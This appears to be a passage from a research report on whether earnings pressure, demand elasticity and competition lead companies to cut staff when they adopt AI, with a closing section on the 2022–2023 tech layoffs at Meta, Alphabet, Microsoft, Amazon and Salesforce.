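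The main weakness is that these are answers to hypothetical questions, from the 10.4% of executives who responded. Most replied in late 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when it was probably easier to admit to cutting a budget than to adjusting the accounts. But executives have little reason to falsely claim they would sacrifice value, so Graham and colleagues suggest the true figures may be higher.

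### How a narrow miss isolates the pressure

It is hard to tell from company accounts whether shareholder pressure caused a company to cut jobs and investment, because a company with poor prospects has good reasons to cut both and return cash to shareholders anyway. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2015) gets around this problem by looking at companies that buy back their own shares to avoid narrowly missing an earnings forecast.

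They give the example of a company with 1 billion shares that is about to report earnings of $2.99 a share, one cent below the consensus. It spends $600 million to buy back 10 million shares at $60 each. It gives up about $5 million in after-tax interest on that cash, so its profit falls from $2.990 billion to $2.985 billion. But it now divides that profit among 990 million shares and reports $3.01 a share, which beats the consensus.

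For each company and quarter, the researchers calculated what earnings per share would have been without a buyback. They then compared companies that would have just missed the consensus with companies that would have just met it. Which group a company falls into is largely luck, and the two groups had similar levels and trends of employment and investment beforehand. The main difference is that companies that would have just missed the consensus have a reason to buy back shares. About 3.5% of them made a buyback large enough to add at least a cent to earnings per share, compared with under 1.5% of the other group.

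The data cover 385,488 company-quarters between 1988 and 2010. Over the next four quarters, companies that would have narrowly missed the earnings forecast reduced employment by about 5% of the sample average, relative to those that would have just met it. Their capital expenditure fell by about 10% of the average and their research spending by about 3%. They also reduced their cash holdings, but did not borrow more or sell new shares.

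The effect on jobs looks too large for buybacks alone to explain. For every $1 million of assets, it amounts to half an employee, which would save about $25,000 a year if each employee costs $50,000, while the extra buybacks came to between $1,300 and $3,700. Either the estimate is too high, or companies close to missing their earnings targets were also cutting costs to raise their profits. In the second case, companies would still be responding to earnings pressure, but buybacks would be only part of the mechanism.

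Almeida and colleagues have some evidence that the earnings target matters, rather than some other feature of these companies. Jobs and investment fell mainly at companies whose annual statements to shareholders mentioned earnings per share, which often means that executives' bonuses depend on it. The falls were also concentrated at companies with good access to finance. Companies without it, which could rarely afford a large buyback, showed no significant effect. If expensive outside finance or heavy debt had caused the cuts, the pattern would have been almost the reverse. Companies can evidently cut jobs under pressure from investors even when they have the money to keep everyone.

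It is less clear that the cuts did harm. On average, companies that bought back shares to meet a forecast later earned about the same return on their assets as those that met it without needing to. Share prices reacted 0.23% less favourably when a company had cut jobs, research or capital expenditure in the same quarter. This is only suggestive, because companies choose whether to make such cuts. The companies may have been cutting work of little value.

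A follow-up study by Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues, *Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, casts doubt on the idea that these companies are trimming waste. A company trimming waste would probably start with its least productive plants, but the study used Census data and found that companies cut across the board, regardless of plant productivity. Trade unions may be part of the reason, because they can make it hard for a company to concentrate cuts where it wants. The researchers note that cuts are short-termism only if they do long-term damage, and that there was little evidence on this before their study.

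### Research spending at companies that just meet forecasts

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, studied about 1,500 American companies, most of them large, between 1990 and 2018. Far more of them reported profits just above analysts' forecasts than just below, which would be unlikely if managers had no control over the profits they reported. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it. Selling, general and administrative spending, which includes advertising and much office payroll, grew 3.5 points less. There was no clear difference in capital expenditure.

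This comparison finds cuts among companies just above the line, while the buyback study found them just below it, because the two studies sort companies by different profit figures. Almeida and colleagues used what each company would have earned without a buyback, which puts companies under pressure below the line. Terry used reported profits, and by the time those are reported, the companies that gave in to pressure have moved above it.

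Companies partly control whether their reported profits meet the forecast, so those that just met it may differ in other ways from those that just missed it. A company with a large research budget, for example, can more easily find something to postpone. Terry says the comparison is not causal evidence and treats it as a way to detect manipulation. Over the next four years, growth in the number of patents was 23 points lower at companies that just met the forecast, which is some evidence that the cuts were real and not just relabelled spending.

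Managers have personal reasons to meet earnings forecasts. Chief executives and finance chiefs at companies that narrowly met the forecast earned 3.6% more than those at companies that narrowly missed it. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave within a year, when the average risk of leaving was about 12%.

The two studies also differ on which investment falls most. Terry's results fit Stein's model, in which managers protect buildings and equipment and cut spending that counts as a running cost. In the buyback study, capital expenditure fell most. This makes sense if the companies needed cash, since cancelling a building saves cash at once. A company that needs cash might reconsider its data centres as well as its spending on AI training.

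Terry then built a model of the whole economy to estimate the effects of this pressure. In the model, managers enjoy running large research programmes and would otherwise spend too much on them, so boards punish them for missing profit targets. The pressure makes the average company about 1% more valuable. It also slows national economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, because companies cut research without considering how much other companies learn from it. In alternative versions of the model, the loss ranges from about 0.02 to 0.06 points.

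The gain in company value deserves less confidence than the other results because the model's assumptions rule out a loss. Boards in the model choose the amount of pressure that maximises the company's value, and they can choose none. The model shows that pressure could benefit shareholders if managers tend to overspend. Stein and Michael Jensen disagreed about whether they do.

### Listed and private companies

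If pressure leads every listed company to invest less, comparing companies just above and just below an earnings forecast will not show it, because both groups will have cut investment. This could be important, because in Terry's model, managers who cannot predict their profits precisely make cuts early to be safe, so the gap between the two groups shrinks while the total effect grows.

Asker and colleagues tried to measure the wider effect of short-term earnings pressure by comparing listed companies with private ones, which have no share price to protect and are often run by their owners. Their data cover 4,360 listed and 99,040 private American companies from 2001 to 2011. They matched companies of similar size in the same industry and found that the private ones invested substantially more. Private companies' investment also responded about four times as strongly to changes in investment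 opportunities.

Private companies differ from listed ones in many ways, so the researchers tested whether share prices explained the difference in investment. In industries where share prices hardly react to earnings news, listed and private companies responded equally to new opportunities. The gap was wider in industries where share prices react more, because listed companies there responded less. The researchers also followed companies that listed without raising new money. After listing, these companies invested less and became as unresponsive to new opportunities as other listed companies.

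The study's main weakness is that few listed companies resemble private ones. The median listed company had assets of $392 million and the median private one had $1.2 million, so the matched sample consists of small listed companies and large private ones. The low responsiveness extended to nine-tenths of listed companies, but the largest tenth were substantially more responsive. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are in that tenth, so the study gives little reason to think that being listed distorts their investment.

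The study also doesn't show whether the private companies were investing wisely. An owner who answers to nobody may invest too much in a passing boom. Asker and colleagues also acknowledge contrary evidence. Listed natural-gas producers respond more strongly to gas prices than private ones do. A study of manufacturers that left the stock market found no productivity gains afterwards, though one might expect some if escaping short-term pressure had been a main reason for leaving.

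The type of shareholder a company has may matter, as well as whether it is publicly listed. In 1982 American regulators made it legally safer for companies to buy back their shares. Kroen (2021), in *Do myopic firm owners trade off payouts for investment?*, found that companies with more short-term shareholders then increased their payouts by 1% of total assets and reduced their investment by a similar amount. This study is closer to a natural experiment than the comparison with private companies, although companies that already had little to invest in may have attracted short-term shareholders.

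### The sceptical case

People have complained about short-termism in American business for decades, but some scholars doubt that it has done much damage. Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that if companies had been turning down good projects since the 1980s, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits have stayed high. He adds that investors seem patient enough to pay a great deal for companies that expect to lose money for years. In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2020), Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, looks for harm across the whole economy and does not find the signs that a severe problem should leave.

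If short-term earnings pressure reduces investment, the effect should appear in research spending, among other places. According to *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented*, research spending grew from $31 billion in 1980 to $297 billion in 2013. Consumer prices nearly tripled over that period, so real spending rose a little more than threefold, still faster than the economy grew.

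Kaplan also thinks critics exaggerate the effect of buybacks, because companies that pay out cash often raise new money at the same time. If a company earns $100 million, returns $90 million to shareholders, and raises $70 million from new loans and shares, its net payout is $20 million. By this measure, American companies distribute only around 20% of their after-tax profit.

These arguments are strong against the claim that the stock market makes American companies invest far too little, but weaker against the studies of earnings targets, whose claim is much smaller. Terry estimates that 30 years of short-termism would leave national output about 1.4% lower than it would otherwise have been, an effect too small to see in a graph of profits or research spending. Research can grow quickly across the economy while particular companies postpone some of it to meet a forecast, and a few companies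 can pay for buybacks by cutting staff even when net payouts are low overall. High valuations for loss-making companies are also consistent with Stein's model, which predicts less pressure on young companies than on mature ones.

The sceptics' arguments are harder to reconcile with the findings of Asker and colleagues. If nine-tenths of listed companies were investing far too little, private rivals should be taking their customers, and buyout firms should be able to make them more productive just by removing the pressure. But manufacturers that left the stock market showed no productivity gains. It seems more likely that the gap between listed and private companies reflects several differences between them, including short-termism.

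The sceptics are therefore probably right that short-termism does limited damage to the economy as a whole. But a layoff is a decision by one company at one time, and the narrower studies make it plausible that an approaching earnings target can lead a company to lay off staff it would otherwise have kept.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies isolates the effect of earnings pressure on AI adoption or on AI-attributed layoffs. Their most recent data end in 2018, before companies had coding assistants or AI support agents. FCLTGlobal does apply the argument to AI, suggesting that some cost cuts that companies present as gains from AI may have more to do with pleasing investors and with executives' own pay. It also reports that nearly half of corporate executives describe their board as an unexpected source of short-term pressure, but it does not test whether that pressure changes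 what companies do with AI.

Layoffs differ from the spending cuts in these studies because they require severance pay up front, whereas cancelling an advertising campaign in the last month of a quarter raises that quarter's profit. But Terry notes that investors mostly follow "Street" profits, an adjusted figure that often leaves out severance. So a layoff early in the year can help a company meet that year's forecast, even if it initially costs more than it saves. Earnings pressure should therefore affect the size and timing of layoffs over a year or so more than it affects last-minute decisions.

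Researchers could test this by comparing companies about to narrowly miss their yearly earnings forecast with companies about to meet it, and counting how many in each group announce layoffs and credit AI. If AI is already doing the work, the two groups should announce such layoffs about equally often, because a one-cent difference in earnings does not change how well a support agent answers queries. It would be harder to test whether companies close to a miss had cut spending on training staff to use AI, because companies rarely report that spending.

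It is also hard to tell how many job cuts are caused by activist investors, who buy shares in a company and campaign for changes. Activists wrote to Meta and Alphabet in 2022 to demand lower costs, for example, but they tend to choose companies that have already let their costs grow, and many of those companies would have cut staff anyway.

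## How customer demand and competition affect the choice to cut staff

A company with patient owners and no earnings target may still cut staff when it adopts an AI productivity tool. If customers would buy little more of its product at a lower price, the company has little use for the extra output the tool makes possible, however long it is willing to wait for a return. Competition can also push patient companies into staff cuts that leave all of them with lower profits than if none had made them.

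### When extra sales save jobs

How much of the extra output customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out its effect on employment in a simple case. An industry's output is q = A × L, where L is the number of workers and A is the output of each. Labour is the only cost, and competition forces the price down to the cost of production, so the price is p = w / A, where w is the wage. If customers buy the quantity D(p) at that price, and companies produce just enough to supply them, then:

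L = D(p) / A

When A rises, companies need fewer workers for each unit they sell, but the price falls and they sell more units. Suppose the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, and output per worker rises from 1 to A. The price falls to 1/A of its old level, and sales rise to A^e times theirs. Dividing sales by output per worker gives:

new employment / old employment = A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

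In the example of 1,000 workers who each produce 25% more, A is 1.25 and the price falls by 20%. A 25% productivity gain is realistic, since most experiments in real workplaces find gains of 15% to 30%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

| Price elasticity of demand | Change in sales | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 800 |
| 0.5 | +12% | 894 |
| 1 | +25% | 1,000 |
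| 1.5 | +40% | 1,118 |
| 2 | +56% | 1,250 |

Employment grows if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. A more powerful tool makes either change larger. If output per worker doubled, 1,000 jobs would become 707 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1,414 at an elasticity of 1.5. So rapid improvement in AI is not by itself a reason to expect job losses.

Productivity gains can add jobs in an industry at one time and cut them at another. In the nineteenth century, the output of American cotton workers rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth was 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. At the cotton elasticities, a 25% gain in output per worker would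 have turned 1,000 jobs into about 1,287 in 1810 and about 804 in 1995.

Bessen argues that people buy a product for its most valuable uses first. When cloth was expensive, a lower price let people buy a second set of clothes, and later curtains. Once they had all the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales very little. An AI tool should therefore create jobs where many customers still cannot afford what they need, and eliminate jobs where customers already have nearly all they want. Software that searches legal documents seems to have created jobs, since paralegal employment grew as the software spread. A company in a saturated market could be right to cut staff even if its shareholders were willing to wait ten years for a return.

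### Why the threshold is often higher than 1

The formula assumes that the company passes the whole saving on to customers. If it cuts its price by only 10% and keeps the rest as profit, employment at an elasticity of 1.5 falls to about 937 instead of rising to 1,118. The elasticity would have to exceed 2.1 for the company to need more workers than before.

Labour is also rarely the only cost. If wages make up 40% of a company's costs, a 25% gain in output per worker reduces total costs by 8%, and the elasticity of demand has to exceed about 2.7 for the company to need more staff. The threshold is higher when the tool helps only one department. If support staff account for a tenth of the company's costs, making them 25% more productive lowers the price of the product by at most 2%. At an elasticity of 1.5, a company with 1,000 support staff would then need about 825. Cheaper support brings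 in few extra sales unless better service attracts customers, which may help explain why support teams, like the one at Salesforce, were early targets for cuts.

A company that cuts its price before its rivals can take their customers and grow faster than its industry. If the price elasticity of demand for one company acting alone is 3, it would need 1,563 workers instead of 1,000. But if the elasticity for the whole industry is 0.5, each company will need only 894 once they all have the AI tool. Since rivals can often buy the same tool from the same supplier, a far-sighted company may plan for the smaller number.

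Extra sales also take time to arrive. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a whole economy in which companies can use AI in their existing work immediately but need time to expand. In their model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately reduces hours of paid work by 4.6%, and hours recover as companies expand and new products reach the market. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about 0.25%. If companies could expand instantly, total hours would not fall.

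A patient company has to decide what to do with its spare workers while it waits for sales to catch up. In the earlier example, a worker costs $100,000 a year and severance is $30,000. If recruiting and training a replacement costs another $40,000, laying someone off and replacing them later costs $70,000, or about eight months' pay. The company should therefore keep its spare workers if it expects to wait less than six months, but if it expects to wait two years, it should let them go unless they can do something useful in the meantime. The new jobs may also appear at other companies. Esposito and Zhang found that American companies founded in 1978 or later employed 42% of all workers on payrolls by 1998, while employment at older companies had fallen.

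The formula also assumes that people still do the work, with help from the tool. Bessen notes that if AI replaces people completely, higher sales create no jobs for them. He expected this to be rare for the next ten or twenty years, since only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But he made that prediction before companies had AI agents for coding and customer support.

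Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated what might happen if AI could fill whole jobs. In the simulation, 25 companies hire from a pool of 300 people and an unlimited supply of AI workers, each of which costs 70% of a human wage. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity of demand for each company's product is 1.5, by 4.1 points when it is 2, and by 0.7 points when it is 4. Bessen's formula would give job growth in all three cases. The results differ because the simulated companies grow but give many of the new positions to AI. Growth still greatly limits unemployment, which rises by 23.7 points if companies cannot add positions. Wages are fixed and the parameters are stylised, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts.

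### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technology "so-so" when it is just cheap enough to replace workers but too weak to raise output much. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu gives self-checkout tills and automated phone menus as examples, and calls them "cost-saving devices for firms that just reduce their costs a little bit".

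Suppose a company with 1,000 workers and no costs except labour can automate a fifth of its work. A so-so tool does that work for 5% less than people, so total costs fall by 1%. If the company passes the whole saving to customers and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, sales rise by 1.5% and the company needs 812 workers. An excellent tool does the same work for 95% less, so total costs fall by 19%, sales rise by 37%, and the company needs 1,097 workers. Both tools replace 200 people at first, but only the excellent one lowers the price enough for the extra sales to make up for those lost jobs.

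In Fofanah's simulation, unemployment also rises less when AI is cheaper. It rises by 4.1 points when AI costs 70% of a human wage and by 9.2 points when AI costs as much as a person. At equal cost, companies have no reason to replace employees with AI, but they expand less, and AI workers fill many of the openings because they apply for jobs more often than people do.

So-so automation can appeal more to a patient company than to an impatient one, so a longer horizon does not always protect jobs. If each worker costs $100,000 a year, the so-so tool in the example saves $1 million a year before any change in price. Severance for 200 people costs $6 million, so the layoff takes six years to pay for itself. A company that demands payback within 12 months would reject the layoff. A company with an 8% discount rate that could keep the saving indefinitely would value the saving at $12.5 million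 and go ahead.

### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, describe companies that know exactly how their layoffs will affect demand and still cut more jobs than is good for them. Workers are also customers, so when a company replaces a worker with AI, the worker's lost spending reduces revenue across the industry. The company keeps the whole saving in wages but, if there are N identical companies, bears only 1/N of the loss it causes.

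In the model, each company starts with one worker per task and chooses the share of tasks, α, to automate. The choice depends on three quantities:

- **s** is the saving per automated task, which is the wage w minus the cost c of having AI do the task.
- **ℓ** is the spending that the industry loses per automated task. It equals λ(1 − η)w, where λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits.
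- **k** measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate. Companies start with the easiest, and integrating the next one costs kα.

A company that automates one more task saves s, pays kα and loses ℓ/N in revenue. It stops when the saving no longer exceeds the other two:

each company's choice: α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the companies chose a common rate to maximise their combined profit, they would count the whole loss in revenue:

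jointly best rate: α = (s − ℓ) / k

Neither rate can go below 0 or above 1. In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and they recover 30% of lost wages. With the wage set to 1, s is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If k is 1 and there are five companies, each automates 0.7 − 0.35/5 = 0.63, or 63%, of its tasks. All five would earn more if they each automated only 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, or 35%.

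The model's profit formula also gives the gain from automating when competitors do not. The table shows the change in one company's profit per $100 of its original payroll, compared with when no company automates.

| This company automates | Its four rivals automate 35% | Its four rivals automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | +$6.1 | −$1.7 |
| 63% | +$10.0 | +$2.2 |

The company earns more by automating 63%, whatever its rivals do. All five therefore do so, and each gains $2.2, compared with $6.1 if they had all automated less. The companies are still better off than before they had AI, but workers' income, including what they recover, falls by 44% instead of 24.5%.

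More competition widens the gap between the automation rate companies choose and the rate that would be best for them jointly. A monopoly would bear the whole loss in revenue, so it would automate at the jointly best rate of 35%. Two competing companies would each automate 52.5%, and a very large number would each automate almost 70%.

Companies can even end up worse off than before they had AI, and this is more likely with so-so automation. If AI costs 70% of the wage, replacing $100 of wages saves a company $30 but removes $35 of customer spending. If every task is also equally easy to automate (k = 0), two or more companies will automate everything, and each will lose $5 for every $100 of its original payroll.

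The layoff trap differs from short-termism because the companies have perfect foresight and care only about their true profits. In Stein's model, managers sacrifice their own company's later earnings because investors cannot see what they have given up. In the layoff trap, everyone has full information, and most of the damage falls on rivals. Patient shareholders, private ownership or longer-term bonuses would not change the calculation in the table.

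### Why the paper recommends a tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies and find that only a tax on each automated task fully closes the gap. The tax should equal the part of the loss that a company imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the example, the tax is 0.28, or 28% of the wage, which reduces the saving from 0.70 to 0.42. Each company then chooses to automate 35%.

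A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, raises spending by the same amount however much a company automates, so it does not affect how much the company chooses to automate. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whatever the company chooses, so the most profitable option does not change. Giving workers a share of profits helps slightly, because they spend some of the money on the industry's products. But even if workers received all the profits, companies in the example would automate 58% of their tasks.

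Voluntary agreements fail unless everyone joins. If four of the five companies agreed to maximise their combined profit, they would automate 42%, and each would gain by leaving the agreement. The companies also cannot easily check how much their rivals have automated.

Retraining narrows the gap by raising the jointly best rate of automation, because automation does less damage when displaced workers recover more of their wages. If they recovered 65% of their lost wages instead of 30%, the jointly best rate would rise from 35% to 52.5%. Companies would also automate slightly more, 66.5% instead of 63%, so the gap would halve from 28 percentage points to 14. If displaced workers moved into equally well-paid jobs, the gap would disappear without a tax. If they moved into better-paid ones, companies would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas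 think this unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past usually suffered large and lasting falls in earnings.

The claim that only a tax works applies to the six remedies compared, which do not include a subsidy for employing people. In the model, paying companies 0.28 for each task a person does would reduce the saving from automation by as much as the tax would. The subsidy would cost the government money instead of raising it, but the government would not have to define an automated task, which could be difficult when a programmer and a coding assistant write software together.

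### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model holds wages fixed. If layoffs push wages down, workers become cheaper relative to AI and companies automate less. In the example, a 20% fall in wages reduces the gap from 28 points to about 22. The gap does not close because each company still bears only a fifth of the loss. Workers who keep their jobs also earn less.

The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent 20%, companies in the example would automate about 62% instead of 63%. Even if they spent half, companies would automate 58%.

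Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, reach a similar result in a model of the whole economy where owners both spend and invest. In their numerical example, AI raises the share of income going to owners of capital from 40% to 43% and could eventually raise output by 10%. But owners save more of their income than workers do, so output instead falls by about 7% if the central bank does nothing to encourage spending. They call this a "paradox of productivity" and describe their numbers as highly speculative.

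They are more optimistic than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas about remedies other than a tax on automation. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates far enough, although it may have to accept higher inflation at first and may later be unable to cut rates further. Subsidizing employment or taxing it less would help by making workers cheaper to employ while supporting their incomes. These policies aim to restore total spending and employment rather than to achieve a particular rate of automation. But if they succeed, displaced workers find new jobs sooner, which makes the trap less severe.

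The example covers a single industry, whose workers spend half their income on its products. Few real industries come close to that share, and a laid-off support agent probably spends almost nothing on business software. If the share were 1%, companies would automate 69.9% of tasks, only trivially more than the jointly best rate of 69.3%. The trap matters only if layoffs spread across much of the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that including other industries would make the problem worse, because each layoff would reduce spending in all of them. That is plausible, but it would also make policies that support spending across the whole economy more relevant.

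In the basic model, a task produces the same output whether a person or AI does it, so companies cannot use AI to produce more. In an extension where AI produces more per task, the gap widens because each company automates further to take customers from its rivals. But consumers still spend a fixed share of their income on the industry, so its total revenue does not rise when its prices fall. This assumes a price elasticity of demand of exactly 1. If the elasticity were higher, lower prices could attract spending from elsewhere, and the industry might need some of the workers it would otherwise cut. The model therefore cannot show whether growth would save their jobs.

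Laid-off workers spend less, and a company with a large market share loses more of that spending than a small rival does, so it has more reason to hold back from cutting staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the worst problems in industries with many small competitors, not among dominant technology companies. The trap is therefore a weak explanation for layoffs at Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta.

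The model has only one period, so it leaves out the J-curve and the time that workers need to find new jobs. It cannot show whether companies would later regret their layoffs.

The clearest sign of the trap would be mass layoffs across an industry followed by lower profits, because technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block, a payments company that cut nearly half its staff in February 2026, as a sign of where companies are heading. But they accept that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough for the trap to show up in industry profits, and they describe it as a weakness in how markets work rather than a crisis already under way.

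## Tech layoffs from late 2022 to 2024 and the reasons companies gave

Technology companies laid off more than 400,000 people in 2022 and 2023. The best-known layoffs came between November 2022 and March 2023, when few companies had an AI productivity tool that could do much of their staff's work. Meta announced its first mass layoff on 9 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These layoffs therefore give some idea of how large technology companies respond to cost pressure when they can't attribute job cuts to an AI tool.

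Totals for tech layoffs usually come from Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks layoffs through press reports and company statements. The site's figures for 2022 and 2023 appear in IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025), and those for 2024 and 2025 in NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026).

| Year | People laid off | Companies | Average per company |
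|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 164,969 | 1,061 | 155 |
| 2023 | 262,682 | 1,186 | 221 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 | 278 |
| 2025 | 122,549 | 257 | 477 |

These totals leave out unreported layoffs and jobs that companies chose not to refill. They also rise as late reports come in. *There's only one time tech layoffs have ever happened faster* (Morris, 2023) put the count for 2022 at only 153,160 in January 2023. After 2023 the number of companies making layoffs fell faster than the number of people laid off, probably because many start-ups had already cut what they could or closed.

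### The pressures on technology companies

During the pandemic, people shopped, worked and socialised online, and technology companies hired as if this would last. Microsoft, Alphabet, Salesforce and Meta took on 126,170 people in 2020 and 2021, a combined increase of 35%, according to *Sundar Pichai is taking a leaf out of Mark Zuckerberg's book* (Pringle, 2024). Salesforce grew from about 50,000 employees to 80,000 in three years.

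The US Federal Reserve then made borrowing more expensive by raising interest rates seven times in 2022, from almost zero to more than 4%. Technology shares fell further than most, as Bove (2023) describes in *Salesforce cuts 10% of staff in layoffs*. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, lost a third of its value that year.

Higher interest rates explain only part of the fall in Meta's shares. By October 2022 the shares had lost 55% in 18 months, while those of other big technology companies had lost 19% on average, according to Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending*. Higher rates affected all of these companies, so most of the difference must reflect investors' doubts about Meta itself. Its revenue had just fallen for the first time since it went public, and it was spending heavily on the metaverse, a planned virtual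 world that its managers said might take 10 to 15 years to pay off.

Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, raised these doubts in an open letter to Meta on 24 October 2022. *Less metaverse and more layoffs* (Botros, 2022) lists his three demands: cut staff costs by at least 20%, cut capital expenditure by at least $5 billion from about $30 billion a year, and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse. He thought these steps together would double Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, to $40 billion a year. Gerstner also wanted Meta to keep investing in AI, so he was not asking it to give up long-term investment altogether.

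Gerstner's reasoning was close to the textbook account of hurdle rates. Tech.co's *Meta Investor Slams Zuckerberg, Pushes to Reduce Staff Costs by 20%* quotes him as writing, "Today, the cost of capital has radically changed, and so has Meta's growth rate." He also said Silicon Valley knew that Meta, Google and others could earn similar revenue with far fewer people. His argument was about overstaffing and did not depend on AI doing anybody's job.

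Alphabet received a similar letter on 15 November from TCI, a London hedge fund. TCI's founder, Christopher Hohn, complained that the company had too many employees and paid them too much, and proposed an operating margin of at least 40% for its main Google business, according to Fox Business' *Activist investor TCI calls on Google parent Alphabet to slash costs*. Alphabet's workforce had grown by about 20% a year since 2017. In the third quarter of 2022, its expenses rose 18% while its revenue rose only 6%, according to figures SmartCompany quotes from Hohn's letter.

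Neither investor could force the companies to make cuts. Altimeter owned about 0.1% of Meta and TCI about 0.5% of Alphabet, and the founders of both companies controlled most of the votes. Meta was also reportedly considering layoffs before Gerstner wrote his letter. The letters are better evidence of what shareholders wanted at the time than of what caused the cuts.

### The tax rule on software development

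From 2022, a change in American tax law added to the pressure. Companies had been able to deduct the whole cost of research, including programmers' pay, from taxable profit in the year they spent the money. A 2017 law required them, starting in 2022, to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and fifteen for work done abroad. The first year counted as half a year, so a company could deduct only 10% of its domestic research cost in that year.

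Suppose a software company earns $10 million and spends all of it on American programmers. It has made no profit, and before 2022 it would have owed no tax. Under the new rule it can deduct only $1 million in the first year, so it owes $1.89 million, which is the 21% federal rate on a taxable profit of $9 million. If its income and spending stay the same, it deducts $3 million in the second year and owes $1.47 million. By the sixth year, its deductions for current and earlier spending total $10 million and it owes no tax, but by then it has paid $5.25 million earlier than it otherwise would have.

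This could be a serious problem for a small software company with little cash, but large companies could afford it much more easily. Meta's 2022 accounts include $3.3 billion of deferred tax benefits, probably largely because of this rule. That means Meta owed that much tax sooner than its reported profits would imply, but it also spent $27.9 billion buying back its own shares that year. The rule had little effect on reported profit because accounting standards treat it mostly as a difference in timing, so it gave companies little reason to cut staff to meet an earnings target.

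None of the chief executives of the five large companies discussed below mentioned the tax rule in their layoff announcements. The number of people laid off in the industry also fell by 42% between 2023 and 2024, while the rule was still in force. The rule probably contributed to layoffs at smaller firms but was not the main cause of the wave. In July 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research, starting with the 2025 tax year. Companies must still spread deductions for research abroad over fifteen years.

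### What five large companies told their staff

Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce announced about 78,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023, a little under a fifth of the Layoffs.fyi total for the two years. The financial figures below are for 2022, except Microsoft's, which are for the fiscal year ending in June 2023, and Salesforce's, which are for the fiscal year ending in January 2023.

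| Company | Jobs cut | Share of staff | Revenue, $ billion | Net profit, $ billion | AI in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Nov 2022 | 11,000 | 13% | 116.6 (−1%) | 23.2 (−41%) | Spending priority |
| Meta, Mar 2023 | 10,000 | 12% | as above | as above | Spending priority |
| Alphabet, Jan 2023 | 12,000 | 6% | 282.8 (+10%) | 60.0 (−21%) | Spending priority |
| Microsoft, Jan 2023 | 10,000 | under 5% | 211.9 (+7%) | 72.4 (−1%) | Spending priority |
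| Amazon, Jan and Mar 2023 | 27,000 | about 9% of corporate staff | 514.0 (+9%) | −2.7 (from +33.4) | None |
| Salesforce, Jan 2023 | up to 8,000 | 10% | 31.4 (+18%) | 0.2 (−86%) | None |

None of the five said that AI had replaced the people who were leaving. In *Mark Zuckerberg’s Message to Meta Employees* (Zuckerberg, 2022), Meta's chief executive admitted that he had expected the pandemic's surge in online commerce to be permanent. The surge faded, and a weaker economy, more competition and less data for targeting adverts left revenue well below forecast. He mentioned AI only as one of the areas that would get more resources, alongside advertising and the metaverse. He said the cuts would fall especially hard on recruiters because Meta planned to hire fewer people, as one would expect from a company reversing a hiring spree.

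Meta announced its second round of layoffs, covering 10,000 jobs, on 14 March 2023 and also closed 5,000 vacancies. Zuckerberg emphasised AI more this time, calling it "our single largest investment", but still attributed the layoffs to slower growth, too many layers of management and low-priority projects. He also promised staff AI tools that would help engineers write better code faster, but presented them as an investment for the years ahead and did not link them to the layoffs.

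Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave much the same explanation in *A difficult decision to set us up for the future*, telling staff that the company had "hired for a different economic reality than the one we face today". He named AI as an opportunity and added that "being constrained in some areas allows us to bet big on others". Love, Alba and Bergen (2023) noted in *Google parent Alphabet is slashing 12,000 jobs* that the layoffs followed pressure from investors.

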